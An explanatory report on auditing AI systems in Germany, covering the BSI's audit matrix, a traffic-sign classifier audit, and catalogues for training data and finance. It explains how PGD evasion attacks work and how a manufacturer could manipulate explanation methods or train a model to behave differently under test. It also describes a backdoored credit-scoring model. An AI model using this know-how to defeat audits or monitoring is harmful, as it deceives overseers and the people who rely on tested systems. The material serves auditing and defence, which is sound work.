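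One of the ten talks at the 2021 workshop, on Microsoft's maturity model for developing and operating machine learning, shows why the strong columns are strong. The maturity model tracks whether a team records its training runs and can repeat them, which an auditor can check without understanding the network. It addresses traceability and risk management directly, but helps with security or robustness only if someone adds suitable acceptance criteria, such as a minimum accuracy under attack.

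A talk on biometrics illustrated the difference between performance and security. Existing standards limit how often a system may accept the wrong person and require protection against fakes. A system can meet both requirements and still be vulnerable to an attack on the underlying model, because a test with ordinary strangers includes no input designed to deceive the model. The talk proposed adding tests for such attacks, checks that the model relies on the face rather than the background, and requirements to protect the model from being copied.

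Safety and robustness lacked agreed methods. According to a talk on cameras in automated vehicles, definitions of robustness often focus on the worst case, which may be too strict, and nobody has settled how much uncertainty is tolerable. The BSI's threat lists lack the same threshold, and an auditor can't give a verdict without one.

### How the authors chose the scores

Berghoff and colleagues first scored the applications described in the individual talks, using their own experience and intuition. They then combined the scores into one matrix, taking the highest score for each cell to show what was already possible in principle. They published only the combined matrix, to avoid misunderstandings about individual speakers' work.

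Using the maximum instead of the mean makes a large difference. If three talks score 2, 7 and 4 for the same cell, the maximum is 7 and the mean is about 4.3. A hospital whose system resembles the one that scored 2 would learn little from the maximum.

The problem grows when a reader looks at several columns together. The following scores are invented.

| | Security | Interpretability | Traceability |
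|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| System B | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| System C | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Maximum | 7 | 8 | 9 |

Each of the three systems has a score of 3 or lower somewhere, and none has more than one of the scores in the bottom row. So nobody has built the system that the bottom row suggests, one that auditors can examine well in every respect. Building it may be impossible, since the trade-offs described in 2021 mean that a gain in one column may cause a loss in another.

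A talk about steering a car shows how this could happen. Researchers from Vienna and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had built a lane-keeping system in which larger networks process the camera images, but only 19 artificial neurons make the final decisions, few enough for the researchers to work out what each one does. Such a system could raise the maximum for interpretability considerably, but it would not help an auditor who has to examine a face recognition network with millions of parameters.

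Maxima also hide progress, which the matrix was meant to track over time. If the scores of 2 and 4 both rise to 6 over the next year, the mean rises from 4.3 to 6.3, but the maximum remains 7.

It is still reasonable to use the maximum to plan research. If the best score in a cell is low, the problem needs work everywhere, whereas a cell with one high score may only need an existing method to be applied to other uses. But a low score may also mean that no speaker discussed the subject. The speakers had never seen the matrix, which was designed after the workshop, and no talk covered every aspect. Ten talks can easily miss a good method developed elsewhere.

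The broad ranking of the columns is more reliable than any single score, because the 2021 review of research had found the same weaknesses. But several people worked on both papers, so they are not fully independent.

The whitepaper calls the scores rough estimates that readers should not overrate, and describes the matrix as one of several possible views of the subject. Despite its name, the matrix is not a certification scheme under German or European law. There was also no written rule for what separates, say, a 6 from a 7, so a later group could award different scores even if nothing had changed. Such a rule might reserve the highest scores for methods with which two independent auditors reach the same result.

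### What happened after 2022

Berghoff and colleagues planned to write scoring rules for every cell within a year. They then wanted to apply the matrix to important uses and update it until the AI Act came into operation, hoping to make the Act easier to apply. The rules appear not to have been published. Von Twickel showed the matrix again in June 2023, 13 months after its publication, and proposed comparing several matrices to cover different uses and changes over time, but his slides contained no scoring rules. Fraunhofer HHI's *Evaluation of the Quality of AI Systems*, a web page that cites work from 2026, still presents the matrix as an initial concept.

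The workshops seem to have produced no further papers either. The BSI describes the series as yearly, but it and HHI list only the whitepapers of 2021 and 2022. Von Twickel invited his audience to a workshop in Berlin on 10 November 2023 about the new challenges of generative AI. If it took place, its results have not appeared in the series.

The 2022 scores leave a considerable gap because they came from talks about cars, medicine, biometrics and similar uses. Scores for language models would probably be worse. Even performance, one of the better-scoring columns in the matrix, is harder to audit when a question has many acceptable answers.

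The plan to start with specific uses has worked better than the matrix. The mobility projects that von Twickel presented in 2023 turned requirements for robustness and security into tests with pass marks. In 2024, the BSI published prototype criteria and test procedures, developed with Fraunhofer HHI, for the reliability and safety of medical diagnostic systems. The BSI has also issued a catalogue for banks and insurers, which d-fine describes in *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance*.

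The inspection companies have also extended their methods. At the 2021 workshop, TÜV Austria presented an audit catalogue that it had used on an app for detecting skin cancer. The audit revealed problems with personal data and bias. At the time, the catalogue covered only low-risk systems trained on labelled examples. In September 2025, TÜV AUSTRIA (2025) presented a successor for safety-critical applications, which should make safety easier to audit.

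Auditors now also have a method for systems already in operation. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act* describes a technical specification from the European standards organisation ETSI for turning legal requirements into measurable criteria and monitoring them continuously. This suits models that change every few weeks much better than a yearly report does. But it only covers what people already know how to measure, so it doesn't solve the problem of detecting unknown attacks.

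Interpretability has made the least convincing progress. In 2021, HHI saw explanation methods as a scientific foundation for auditing, but by 2025 the BSI questioned whether anyone could use them securely and reliably in assessments. The interpretability column might well get lower scores if it were assessed again.

Nobody has published new scores, so we can't tell how far any cell has moved. More criteria alone don't justify a higher score, because auditors also have to be able to apply them. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) tested this by trying to certify a publicly available AI system with another catalogue, the Fraunhofer AI Assessment Catalogue. They still describe certification as complex, and they had to consider, among other questions, how to assess a system that its developers may no longer maintain and never intended for certification.

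## Testing a requirement on a real model: the traffic sign audit

In a project called AIMobilityAuditPrep, the BSI applied requirements for AI in vehicles to a trained model and reached a verdict on it. It worked with ZF, a large German supplier of car parts, and TÜV Informationstechnik, a company that tests IT security. The project lasted twelve months, according to the trade site B2B Cyber Security. The aim was to develop general requirements and the methods and tools for testing them. The BSI's web page for the final results, *AIMobilityAuditPrep* (2022), limits the scope to certain aspects of cars.

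In the 2023 conference paper *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications*, Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues describe how they wrote 50 requirements and tested a network that recognises traffic signs against three of them. The network failed one and passed two.

### Fifty requirements from existing vehicle standards

Before a new type of car may go on the road, an authority has to approve it, a process known as homologation. The safety and security standards date from a time when ordinary software controlled cars. ISO 26262 covers the safety of electronic functions, and UN Regulation R 155 covers how manufacturers organise their cybersecurity. Neither addresses the weaknesses specific to neural networks.

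The project team searched such standards for anything that could apply to AI, then reworded or supplemented it. For example, ISO 26262 recommends stress tests and tests in which engineers deliberately cause faults. The team derived Requirement 7 from these: "The performance shall be compliant to the allowed worst-case error." The standard also recommends comparing a program's design with its finished code. A neural network has no readable code, so Requirement 33 requires an explanation of the model's decisions instead.

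The 50 requirements cover performance, robustness, explainability, external monitoring and documentation. Some apply to the whole vehicle system and others only to the AI inside it. The team left fairness and privacy to later research.

ISO 26262 sorts vehicle functions into four risk levels, from ASIL A (the lowest) to ASIL D, based on how likely a hazard is to arise, how well people can control it and how badly it could injure them. Alagarswamy and colleagues noted how strongly they recommend each requirement at each level, so that an auditor can pick out the relevant ones. They highly recommend Requirement 7 at all four levels, so the same wording applies to a dashboard display and to a car that brakes on its own. Only the size of the allowed error could make the requirement stricter for one than for the other, and the wording doesn't specify that size.

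### The choice of a traffic sign assistant

The team compared ten driving functions to find one that matters for safety, is simple enough to audit, is a realistic target for attackers, needs few resources and resembles other functions. It ruled out route planning because it does not directly affect safety, driver monitoring because attacks on it seemed unrealistic, and collision avoidance because it usually needs larger models and has fewer public data sets.

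The remaining candidates were lane keeping, the detection of other road users and the traffic sign assistant. The team chose the assistant because it was the simplest of the three and they wanted to try as many requirements as possible. It also matters least for safety, since it only shows the driver which signs currently apply. For the audit, the team assumed risk level ASIL A, which might apply if another system used the recognised signs to adjust the car's speed. Starting with the simplest function was sensible, but it means the requirements have proved workable only on an easy case.

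The network was a ResNet-18, a common design for image recognition. The team trained it on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public collection of photographs showing 43 kinds of sign. In a car, other software would first find the sign in the camera image and cut it out. The audit covered only the network that names the sign in the cut-out picture. According to von Twickel, the network named the sign correctly in more than 99% of ordinary photographs.

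### Requirement 7 becomes a test

An audit in this project has three steps. The auditor fills in whatever the requirement leaves open and justifies the choice, then describes the procedure, and finally gives a pass or fail verdict.

For Requirement 7, the team measured performance as accuracy, the share of signs the network classifies correctly, and required more than 90% to pass. It chose heavy rain as the worst case because such rain is common in Germany. Software then added rain to photographs not used in training. In a second version of the test, the team replaced the rain with an evasion attack called PGD. The table combines the paper with the exact counts from von Twickel's slides.

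| Requirement | What the auditor checked | Finding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, with rain | Accuracy above 90% in simulated heavy rain | 2,031 of 2,580 correct (78.72%) | Failed |
| 7, with an attack | Accuracy above 90% under a PGD attack | 552 of 2,580 correct (21.40%) | Failed |
| 30 | Training, test and evaluation data are independent | Code and documents showed three separate sets | Passed |
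| 33 | Decisions depend on the sign's figure, colour or shape | Explanations pointed to the centre of the image | Passed |

(One of the slides numbers the last two requirements 14 and 32, so it is safer to cite their wording.)

A different random selection of photographs would have given slightly different figures. For the rain test, the usual margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 · √(0.787 · 0.213 / 2,580) ≈ 0.016,

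or 1.6 percentage points either way. The margin for the attack is the same after rounding. The network missed the pass mark by 11 points in the rain and by almost 69 under attack, so chance explains neither failure. The formula assumes that the photographs are independent of each other, and several may show the same physical sign. But even if the 2,580 photographs showed only 86 signs, and the network got either all 30 pictures of a sign right or all 30 wrong, the margin would be less than 9 points.

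### How the PGD attack works

PGD stands for projected gradient descent. Like the fast gradient sign method, it uses the gradient to find out which way to change each number in the input. But it moves in small steps and calculates the gradient again after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)))

Here xₜ is the altered input after t steps and α is the step size. The clip operation enforces the attacker's budget ε. If a number has moved more than ε from its original value, clipping sets it back to the limit.

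Small steps can find errors that one large step misses. Suppose a model has a single input of 0.5, an attack may change it by up to 0.3, and the model gives a wrong answer only between 0.6 and 0.7. The loss rises until 0.65 and then falls. The fast gradient sign method moves to 0.8 in one step, where the answer is correct. PGD with steps of 0.05 moves to 0.55, 0.60 and then 0.65, where it finds the error.

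### What would count as passing

Alagarswamy and colleagues say they chose heavy rain and 90% accuracy only to demonstrate the procedure. In a real audit, experts on the particular use would have to justify both choices, a large task that the paper leaves open. At 90% accuracy, the model would get about two signs wrong on a rainy trip past 20 signs.

Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. The number 2,580 is 43 times 60, which suggests that the team used 60 photographs of each of the 43 kinds of sign. If so, a network could misread every photograph of four kinds of sign, including stop signs, and still pass with 90.7% accuracy. A manufacturer could prevent this by setting a separate minimum for each kind of sign or by counting dangerous confusions more heavily.

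Alagarswamy and colleagues want experts to judge whether the strength and structure of the simulated raindrops are realistic. Real rain also leaves drops on the windscreen and makes wet signs reflect headlights. The network did badly in the simulated rain, which is unsurprising because it had trained only on the standard photographs, without any artificial variations. A manufacturer could add the same simulated rain to the training data and would probably pass the next test. That would not show whether the car read signs better in real rain, so the team wanted later tests with actual hardware.

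#### The strength of the attack

The paper gives the attacker's budget as 0.3 but not the scale or the number of steps. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, every colour value could move by about 76 of the usual 256 brightness levels, almost ten times the limit in the BSI's X-ray experiments. People would easily notice such a change. As with the linear classifier, a supplier might pass by choosing a smaller budget.

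The 21.40% is also an upper limit, because another attack with the same budget might fool the network on attacked photographs it still got right. An attack test can therefore prove that a network has a weakness, but not that it has none.

Some defences make PGD fail without making the network much safer. For example, a supplier might round every brightness value to one of eight levels before it reaches the network. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. An attacker can get around this by preparing the attack on a substitute network without the rounding. An auditor therefore needs several kinds of attack, including at least one designed for the defence being tested.

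PGD alters the digital image, so the attacker needs access to the car's data. Alagarswamy and colleagues consider physical attacks a larger threat and more important to test. The BSI's *Automated driving as an AI application area* gives the example of someone projecting a traffic sign onto the wall of a building. Under Requirement 7, a network that reads the projected speed limit correctly has made no mistake, because accuracy only measures whether it names the sign in the picture. The BSI wants the car to use information about its surroundings to recognise such tricks, so testing has to cover more than the classifier.

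### The earlier study with ETH Zürich and LatticeFlow

The BSI had already tested traffic sign networks in 2020 with the Swiss university ETH Zürich and the company LatticeFlow. *Robustness testing of AI systems* (Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) reports the results, which are more informative than those of the later audit in several respects but include no pass marks.

The audit used two networks trained on the same collection of German traffic signs. One had been pretrained on a large general collection of images and reached 99.0% accuracy on ordinary photographs. The other was smaller, was trained from scratch and reached 97.4%. The training images for both were randomly cropped, rotated and recoloured.

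The study used a stricter measure of robustness than the rain test did. A photograph counted as robust only if the network gave the right answer for every tested variation within a set range, such as all rotations up to 15 degrees. The robustness score is the share of photographs that pass, out of those the network recognised correctly before any change. If the smaller network scored 92%, it would therefore meet a 90% pass mark even though only 89.6% of all the photographs would be both correctly recognised and robust.

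Both networks scored at least 93.9% for random noise, rotation and uniform changes in brightness. They did much worse when some parts of the picture became brighter and others darker, as happens when sunlight falls on half a sign. Their robustness to a single sticker on the sign was very low. An auditor who tested only uniform brightness changes would have greatly overestimated how robust both networks were.

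The networks were even less robust to small changes to every pixel. The smaller network was robust on about half the photographs and the larger one on almost none, although the larger one was more accurate on normal pictures. Berghoff and colleagues attribute differences between the networks partly to their structure and input resolution. The larger network took in 268,203 values per picture and the smaller one 3,072, and many tiny changes can add up to a large effect, as in the linear classifier described earlier.

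Combining changes revealed further weaknesses. The score was 94.7% when the picture was shifted and 93.0% when it was resized, but 85.5% when it was both shifted and resized. If the combination had caused no new errors, at most 12.3% of the photographs (5.3% plus 7.0%) would have failed, but 14.5% did. At least 2.2% of the photographs therefore passed each test separately and failed only when the changes were combined. Rain, dirt, glare and odd angles often occur together on real roads, so results from separate tests can overstate how well a network performs.

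Berghoff and colleagues called it "audacious" to use such brittle models where safety or security depends on them, and they wanted binding test criteria for these uses. However, they had trained both networks with very limited resources and expected car makers' models to be more robust on average. In the meantime, developers can use the detailed results to see when a network fails, for example in direct sunlight, and collect more training pictures taken in those conditions.

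### Separate data sets

Under Requirement 30, the data for training, testing and evaluation must be independent. The auditors read the code and the documentation and found that the three sets shared no photographs. They considered the sets independent and passed the network.

Training and test data can be too similar even when they have no photographs in common. If a moving car takes 30 pictures of the same sign, a developer could put 20 in the training data and 10 in the test data. The network would then be tested on pictures almost identical to those it was trained on. Alagarswamy and colleagues warn against splitting up a recording in this way. The problem, known as data leakage, also occurs in commercial audits. Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, list it among the common pitfalls they met when applying TÜV Austria's audit catalogue.

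The requirement is easy to apply to other systems because it has no threshold to argue about. Every other result also depends on it, since 99% accuracy means little if the test pictures were in the training data.

### Explained decisions

For Requirement 33, the team first defined acceptable decisions as those based on a sign's figure, colours or shape. The auditors then used Grad-CAM, a method that shows which areas of an image contributed most to an answer. It weights each activity map in a late layer of the network by how strongly the answer's score depends on it, then adds the maps into a coarse heat map. The auditors examined heat maps for 60 random photographs of each kind of sign. The red areas were in the centre of the image, and the network passed.

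This is fairly weak evidence. The photographs are cropped around the signs, so the sign is nearly always in the centre. A heat map centred there suggests that the network doesn't rely on the trees at the edge, but it doesn't show whether the network uses the figure, the colours or a scratch in the paint. A network with the yellow-note backdoor described earlier could also pass, because the red area would still be on the sign even in a photograph with the note.

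Two years later the BSI itself cast doubt on such checks. Its *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (2025) accepts that explanation methods help researchers make discoveries and companies improve their models, but its doubts about using them in assessments apply to Grad-CAM too. *BSI* (2025), a short summary by the technology industry network Silicon Saxony, mentions two of the difficulties: explanation methods can disagree, and people can manipulate the results.

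#### Why methods disagree

Suppose a network recognises a stop sign if it detects either the eight-sided shape or the word STOP. One method covers up a single feature at a time. Whichever feature it covers, the other is still visible and the network's answer stays the same, so the method gives neither feature any credit. Another method tries all combinations, finds that the answer changes when both features are missing, and gives each half the credit. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things about the network. Requirement 33 doesn't specify which one an auditor should use, so a manufacturer could try five methods and submit the most flattering heat maps.

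#### How a manufacturer could manipulate an explanation

A small formula shows how someone could go further. Suppose a network's score for "stop sign" is 3b, where b is the brightness of the background. That would be a serious fault. The manufacturer now changes the score to

3b + 100 · (c − d),

where c and d are two neighbouring points in the middle of the sign that have the same value in all the test photographs. Since c − d is always zero, every answer stays the same. But a simple gradient explanation measures how the score would react if one value changed on its own. It gives c and d a weight of size 100 each and the background a weight of 3. The auditor sees a network that apparently concentrates on the middle of the sign.

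Manipulating a deep network takes more effort, but researchers have found many ways to do it. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) reviews attacks on explanation methods and possible defences, and calls for better methods and better ways of evaluating them. Some explanation methods cover or alter parts of an image, which makes it look artificial. A manufacturer can exploit this by training a network to behave well on artificial images and differently on real ones, much as some diesel cars ran more cleanly when their software recognised an emissions test.

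The auditors in AIMobilityAuditPrep had little reason to expect this kind of trick, because the team had built the network itself to try out the requirements. There is more reason to expect it in homologation, where the manufacturer wants to pass and may also supply the model and the explanations. The same caution applies to AIC4, which lets the provider choose the explanation method.

If a heat map highlights the background, the auditor can check whether the network relies on it by pasting the same signs in front of forests, houses and snow and counting how often the answer changes. A manufacturer can prepare for this test too, but the count measures the network's behaviour directly.

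### The statistical tests in TÜV Austria's catalogue

TÜV Austria has been developing its audit catalogue since 2019 and has used it on AI systems already in operation. Schweighofer and colleagues describe its core as "functional trustworthiness", which requires a precise statistical definition of where the system will be used, minimum performance requirements based on risk, and a statistical test on independent samples from that area of use.

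In the traffic sign audit, Alagarswamy and colleagues compared the measured accuracy with 90% without a statistical test. This did no harm because the network failed so clearly. But a network whose true accuracy is slightly below 90% will sometimes score above it by luck. To show with 95% confidence that its true accuracy is higher than 90%, a network needs 96 correct answers out of 100. With 2,580 photographs, about 91% is enough. With a statistical test, the auditor has to decide in advance how much luck to allow for, and manufacturers who test on more photographs can pass with a lower score.

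Defining the area of use is at least as important. "German roads" could mean motorways in summer or mountain villages in January, and a sample can't represent both unless someone has written down the proportions. Schweighofer and colleagues found that inadequate definitions were another common pitfall, as were neglected biases and missing checks for changes in the data over time.

However, a representative sample can hide the failure that Requirement 7 revealed. Suppose 3% of the signs a car passes are in heavy rain, and the network classifies 79% of those correctly and 99% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 98.4%, so it would pass easily. The auditor therefore needs a separate minimum accuracy for rain, and enough rainy photographs to test it. The strongest approach would combine the two methods, using the BSI's worst cases as categories and TÜV Austria's statistics within each one.

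Neither solves the problem of attackers, who don't choose their inputs at random. Schweighofer and colleagues treat robustness separately, giving their current conclusions and plans for further research.

### The follow-up project AIMobilityAudit

A second project, AIMobilityAudit, was under way by June 2023. Von Twickel said it would use more complex systems, try other requirements, test how well current defences work and apply the requirements to systems of industrial quality. It was also meant to produce a technical guideline for homologation. These were the right next steps, because the first audit had used a small network that was not intended for use in a car.

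The guideline seems to exist. In January 2025 the BSI submitted two documents to the United Nations working party on automated and connected vehicles, which prepares international vehicle rules. One was the BSI's *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements* (2025). GlobalAutoRegs' *Working Party on Automated and Connected Vehicles*, an agenda on a website that follows vehicle regulation, lists the other under the same name, as a BSI technical guideline. Their timing and subject suggest they came out of AIMobilityAudit. The title describes a process for deriving requirements, so manufacturers and auditors probably still have to work out limits for each system.

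No follow-up test results comparable to the figures for rain and PGD appear to be public. Without them, we cannot tell whether the requirements work on a car maker's own models, or how much better those models are than the ResNet-18 of 2022.

An international pass mark is also some way off. A proposal for a UN group on AI in vehicles, recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, noted that manufacturers were already presenting vehicles with AI in safety-critical functions, while approval authorities had no frame of reference for auditing how those vehicles had been developed. The group now exists, but in January 2026 it was still working on definitions and collecting use cases, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence informal group status report to GRVA*, and Canada's representative advised experts not to consider regulation mature enough yet.

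## Catalogues for training data, finance and public administration

In the traffic sign audit, Requirement 7 referred to an "allowed" error without defining its size, so the project team had to set the limit. In the summer of 2025 the BSI published three catalogues that tailor such general requirements more closely to particular uses. QUAIDAL covers training data, the *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance* covers banks and insurers, and a German-language catalogue covers generative AI in the federal administration.

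The catalogues reflect an approach the BSI had explained to the Bundestag in 2023. It wanted general security standards for every AI application on the EU market, combined with narrower standards for particular sectors and uses. The finance and administration catalogues are of the narrower kind. QUAIDAL applies to any sector but covers only training data.

### QUAIDAL: from a word in the law to a number

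QUAIDAL stands for "Quality Criteria for AI Training Data in the AI Lifecycle". The BSI announced the draft on 1 July 2025 and aimed it mainly at providers of high-risk AI systems, according to Silicon Saxony. Under the AI Act, the data for such systems must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Competent people can disagree about whether a data set is "sufficiently representative". The BSI wants to break such phrases down into steps that a development team can carry out and someone else can verify.

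*Data quality*, from heise online, gives a shorter version of the legal requirement, quoting the BSI as saying that the data must be "relevant, representative, accurate and complete". Because this version leaves out the Act's qualifiers, a provider with 500 wrong labels among a million records would fail it but might well satisfy the Act.

The catalogue has four levels. The right-hand column below is an illustration for a bank that trains a model on past loans.

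| Level | What it contains | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract criterion | A quality the data should have | Representativeness |
| Data component | A more concrete building block of that quality | The mix of borrowers in the training data |
| Measure | Something the team does | Compare the mix with the expected applicants and correct large gaps |
| Metric or method | A calculation or procedure that shows the result | The distance between the two mixes |

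Representativeness and diversity are two of the ten criteria. The BSI assigns 143 metrics and methods to the ten, covering data collection and cleaning, bias detection and reduction, data protection, governance and audits. Not all 143 are measurements in the strict sense, because a method need not produce a number.

Teams select the building blocks that suit their project. The BSI also published the draft in two machine-readable repositories on the code-sharing platform GitHub and invited outsiders to propose building blocks, measures and metrics. Because the catalogue is machine-readable, a team can connect the catalogue's definitions to the software that prepares the data and repeat the measurements at every update.

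#### Measuring representativeness

Suppose a bank has records of 1,000 past loans and wants to predict which of next year's applicants will repay. It expects the applicants to be a different mix of people from the past borrowers.

| Group | Past loans | Share of the data | Expected share of applicants | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 760 | 76% | 60% | +16 |
| Self-employed | 80 | 8% | 15% | −7 |
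| Pensioners | 130 | 13% | 15% | −2 |
| Students and trainees | 30 | 3% | 10% | −7 |

Total variation distance is a standard statistical measure of how far apart two such mixes are. It adds up the differences without their signs and halves the sum:

½ · (0.16 + 0.07 + 0.02 + 0.07) = 0.16.

The bank would therefore have to replace 16% of its records, or 160 loans, with loans to people from other groups to match the mix of expected applicants. A distance of 0 means the mixes are identical, and a distance of 1 means they have no group in common.

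The data set passes if the limit is 0.20 and fails if it is 0.10. The bank could also get below 0.10 without changing any records. If it merges employees with the self-employed, and pensioners with students, the two groups make up 84% and 16% of the data, compared with the 75% and 25% the bank expects, and the distance falls to 0.09. Merging groups can never increase this metric, so an auditor should ask who chose the groups and whether they did so before seeing the result.

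#### What the metric misses

According to heise online, the BSI's advice on representativeness includes deliberately weighting subgroups and having enough data to cover rare combinations of characteristics. The bank needs both for its loan data. It can weight each student's loan by 0.10/0.03, or about 3.3, and each employee's loan by 0.60/0.76, or about 0.79. If it does the same for the other two groups, the distance drops to 0.

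But the bank still has only 30 loans to students. If six of those borrowers failed to repay, the default rate is 20%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. The true rate could be 6% or 34%, and a model trained on these loans has little chance of telling a reliable student from an unreliable one. A second metric, the effective sample size, makes the cost of weighting visible. It divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares:

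1,000² / 1,261 ≈ 793.

The weighted data are about as informative as 793 unweighted loans. If a bank reports only the distance, it appears to have solved the problem, so the choice of metric can matter as much as the limit.

Both metrics also miss a gap in nearly all loan data. The bank knows who repaid only among the people it approved. If its staff used to reject most self-employed applicants, the 80 in the data are probably the safest of them, and a model will learn that the self-employed are better risks than they are. Comparing group sizes won't reveal this, so someone has to know how the records were created.

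The distance and the effective sample size don't detect poisoning either. An attacker who changes 12 records from "defaulted" to "repaid" doesn't alter the size of any group, so both values stay the same. The BSI counts resistance to manipulation as an important property of training data, but a provider needs other evidence for it, such as signed copies of the original records.

#### The view from practice

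Interviews with practitioners support the BSI's decision to offer a range of metrics. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) found that practitioners judged data by whether it supported a specific claim about the AI, not by a universal checklist. A set of 760 loans may be enough to support the claim that a model can rank employees by risk, but 30 are clearly too few to support the same claim about students. After asking the bank to write down its claims, an auditor could choose the metrics that could refute them.

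The interviewees also described data problems that change form as a project goes on. The bank's shortage of data on student loans begins as a gap in collection. It may show up in validation as an unexplained group of errors, and in operation as complaints from students. The people handling those complaints may not know that the data is the cause. QUAIDAL's emphasis on the early stages therefore makes sense.

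Data protection law complicates the work. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026) compares technical ideas of data quality with the provisions of the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The two laws are compatible on accuracy, since the GDPR requires organisations to correct or erase wrong personal data, but they are harder to reconcile on completeness. The BSI recommends recording as many relevant characteristics as possible to reproduce the target population, while the GDPR limits personal data to what the purpose requires. For example, a bank needs a legal basis for recording who has a disability before it can check whether its data represent people with disabilities.

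A planned European standard, prEN 18284, partly overlaps with QUAIDAL. The project began in September 2024, according to *Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, a page by the German standards institute DIN. The standard is meant to define metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, and to apply to training, validation and test data. Providers would then have two sets of metrics to choose from unless the BSI aligns QUAIDAL with the standard.

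### The finance catalogue and the AICRIV project

The finance catalogue came out of a research contract called AICRIV-Finanz. In its October 2023 tender notice, *Projekt 587 TP 1* (2023), the BSI asked for test criteria, requirements and methods for AI in finance, and for a trial of them on suitable uses. The contractor had 22 months for the work, which also included examining testing tools, recording the state of the art and identifying unsolved problems.

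Bidders for the contract to develop the finance catalogue had to show, with projects from the previous three years, that at least one team member knew complex technical systems in finance, AI in finance, and attacks on AI and defences against them. The BSI asks less of the auditors who apply its cloud catalogue C5, whose experience can be entirely in conventional IT. The stricter requirement applied only to developing the finance catalogue, so a bank that uses it may still hire an auditor with no experience of attacking AI models.

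A sister project, AICRIV-Agrar, had the same task for agriculture. TED's *Projekt 587 Teilprojekt 2* (2023), a notice in the EU's database of public contracts, records the award.

The BSI published the finance catalogue on 2 June 2025. According to the BSI's web page for the catalogue, it was written in English to reach banks and insurers throughout the EU. The page describes the catalogue as support for implementing the AI Act and mentions both technical and document-based testing.

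#### A questionnaire and ten areas

An audit begins with a questionnaire about the system's characteristics and risks. According to a one-page digest by the consultancy iason (2025), the answers determine which parts of the evaluation apply, and a company can carry out the evaluation itself or hire an external auditor. Because the catalogue has almost 100 criteria, leaving out those that don't apply saves a good deal of work. For example, a program that sorts incoming post does not need to be tested for equal treatment of loan applicants.

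The selection is also the step where mistakes are easiest to make. If the bank answers that it uses no outside components, an auditor may skip the checks on suppliers. But the loan model may include a score bought from a credit agency, which an employee regarded as "data" rather than a component. An external auditor should therefore verify the answers before relying on them, but in a self-assessment nobody outside the company does this.

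The ten areas come from iason's digest. The questions show what each could mean for the bank's credit-scoring model.

| Area | What it covers | A question about credit scoring |
|---|---|---|
| AI security and robustness | Evasion, backdoors, model theft, unusual cases, AI-specific incidents | Can an attacker plant a pattern that secures approval? |
| IT security | Access controls, networks, supply chain | Who can change the model file? |
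| Monitoring | Performance over time, anomalies, response to incidents | Would the bank notice a sudden rise in approvals? |
| Performance | Correct function, efficiency, reliability, overfitting | How well does the score predict defaults on new loans? |
| Governance | Responsibilities, policies, staff skills, legal consequences | Who may approve a new version? |
| Human oversight | Whether people can intervene effectively | Do staff correct wrong rejections? |
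| Fairness | Bias, ethical questions, accessibility | Does the model treat age groups differently? |
| Transparency | Explanations, informing users, documentation | Can a rejected applicant learn the reason? |
| Data quality and management | Sources, integrity, consent, documentation | Where did the loan records come from? |
| Development | Technical documentation, choice of model, controlled release | Why did the bank choose this type of model? |

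The finance catalogue is broader than AIC4. Both have criteria on bias, but the finance catalogue also covers ethical questions and accessibility, and it has separate areas for governance and human oversight.

According to d-fine, another consultancy, each criterion comes with specific requirements, suitable test methods, guidance, possible tools and references to laws and standards. These include the AI Act and DORA, an EU regulation on how financial companies must manage IT risks. iason adds that the criteria refer in particular to the AI Act's articles on risk management, transparency, robustness and quality management. A bank that has to prepare documents for the Act can therefore also use them as evidence for the criteria.

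The tools are suggestions. As with the attacks on image classifiers, two auditors using the same tool get comparable results only if they also use the same settings.

#### Reading documents and testing the model

The catalogue combines document checks with technical tests. Three parts of the credit-scoring audit show how much the two can differ. The last column gives the AI Act article on the same subject.

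| Subject | Document check | Technical test | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Written rules let staff overrule the model | Insert wrong rejections and count the corrections | Article 14 |
| Bias | A report names the groups and measures the bank examined | Compare the model's decisions across groups | Article 10 |
| Backdoors | Records show where the training data came from | Search for features that trigger approval | Article 15 |

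An auditor can check human oversight by reading the bank's rules, which takes an hour. Rules that let every loan officer overrule the model may still have no effect, because officers who see hundreds of correct scores learn to trust them. Suppose the auditor mixes 50 applications that the model wrongly rejected into the officers' normal work, and the officers correct 15. The bank would clearly pass the document check, but the test shows that its officers catch about 30% of wrong rejections, with a margin of error of 13 percentage points.

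The bias test requires a choice, and any document check requires it too. In the following invented results, the bank tested the model on 1,000 applicants from each of two age groups.

| Age | Would repay | Approved, of those who would repay | Approved, of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and over | 800 | 720 (90%) | 760 (76%) |
| Under 30 | 600 | 540 (90%) | 620 (62%) |

The model shows no gap in equal opportunity, meaning that younger applicants who would repay are as likely to be approved as older applicants who would. Demographic parity, another common measure, compares overall approval rates and shows a gap of 14 percentage points. A bank can report whichever looks better. Equal opportunity seems the more sensible measure for loans, since approving people who can't repay doesn't help them. But it depends on whether rejected applicants would have repaid, which the bank doesn't know.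 To find out, it would have to lend to a small random sample of them and accept the losses.

#### Searching for a backdoor

The third test concerns a threat that ADVISORI's *AI in finance* (2025) describes in an article about the finance catalogue. In its example, a credit-scoring model with a backdoor passes its normal tests but approves applications with an inconspicuous feature, such as a certain combination of postcodes, and the bank notices only when the loans default. (ADVISORI is a consultancy and uses the article to advertise workshops on preparing for the AI Act.)

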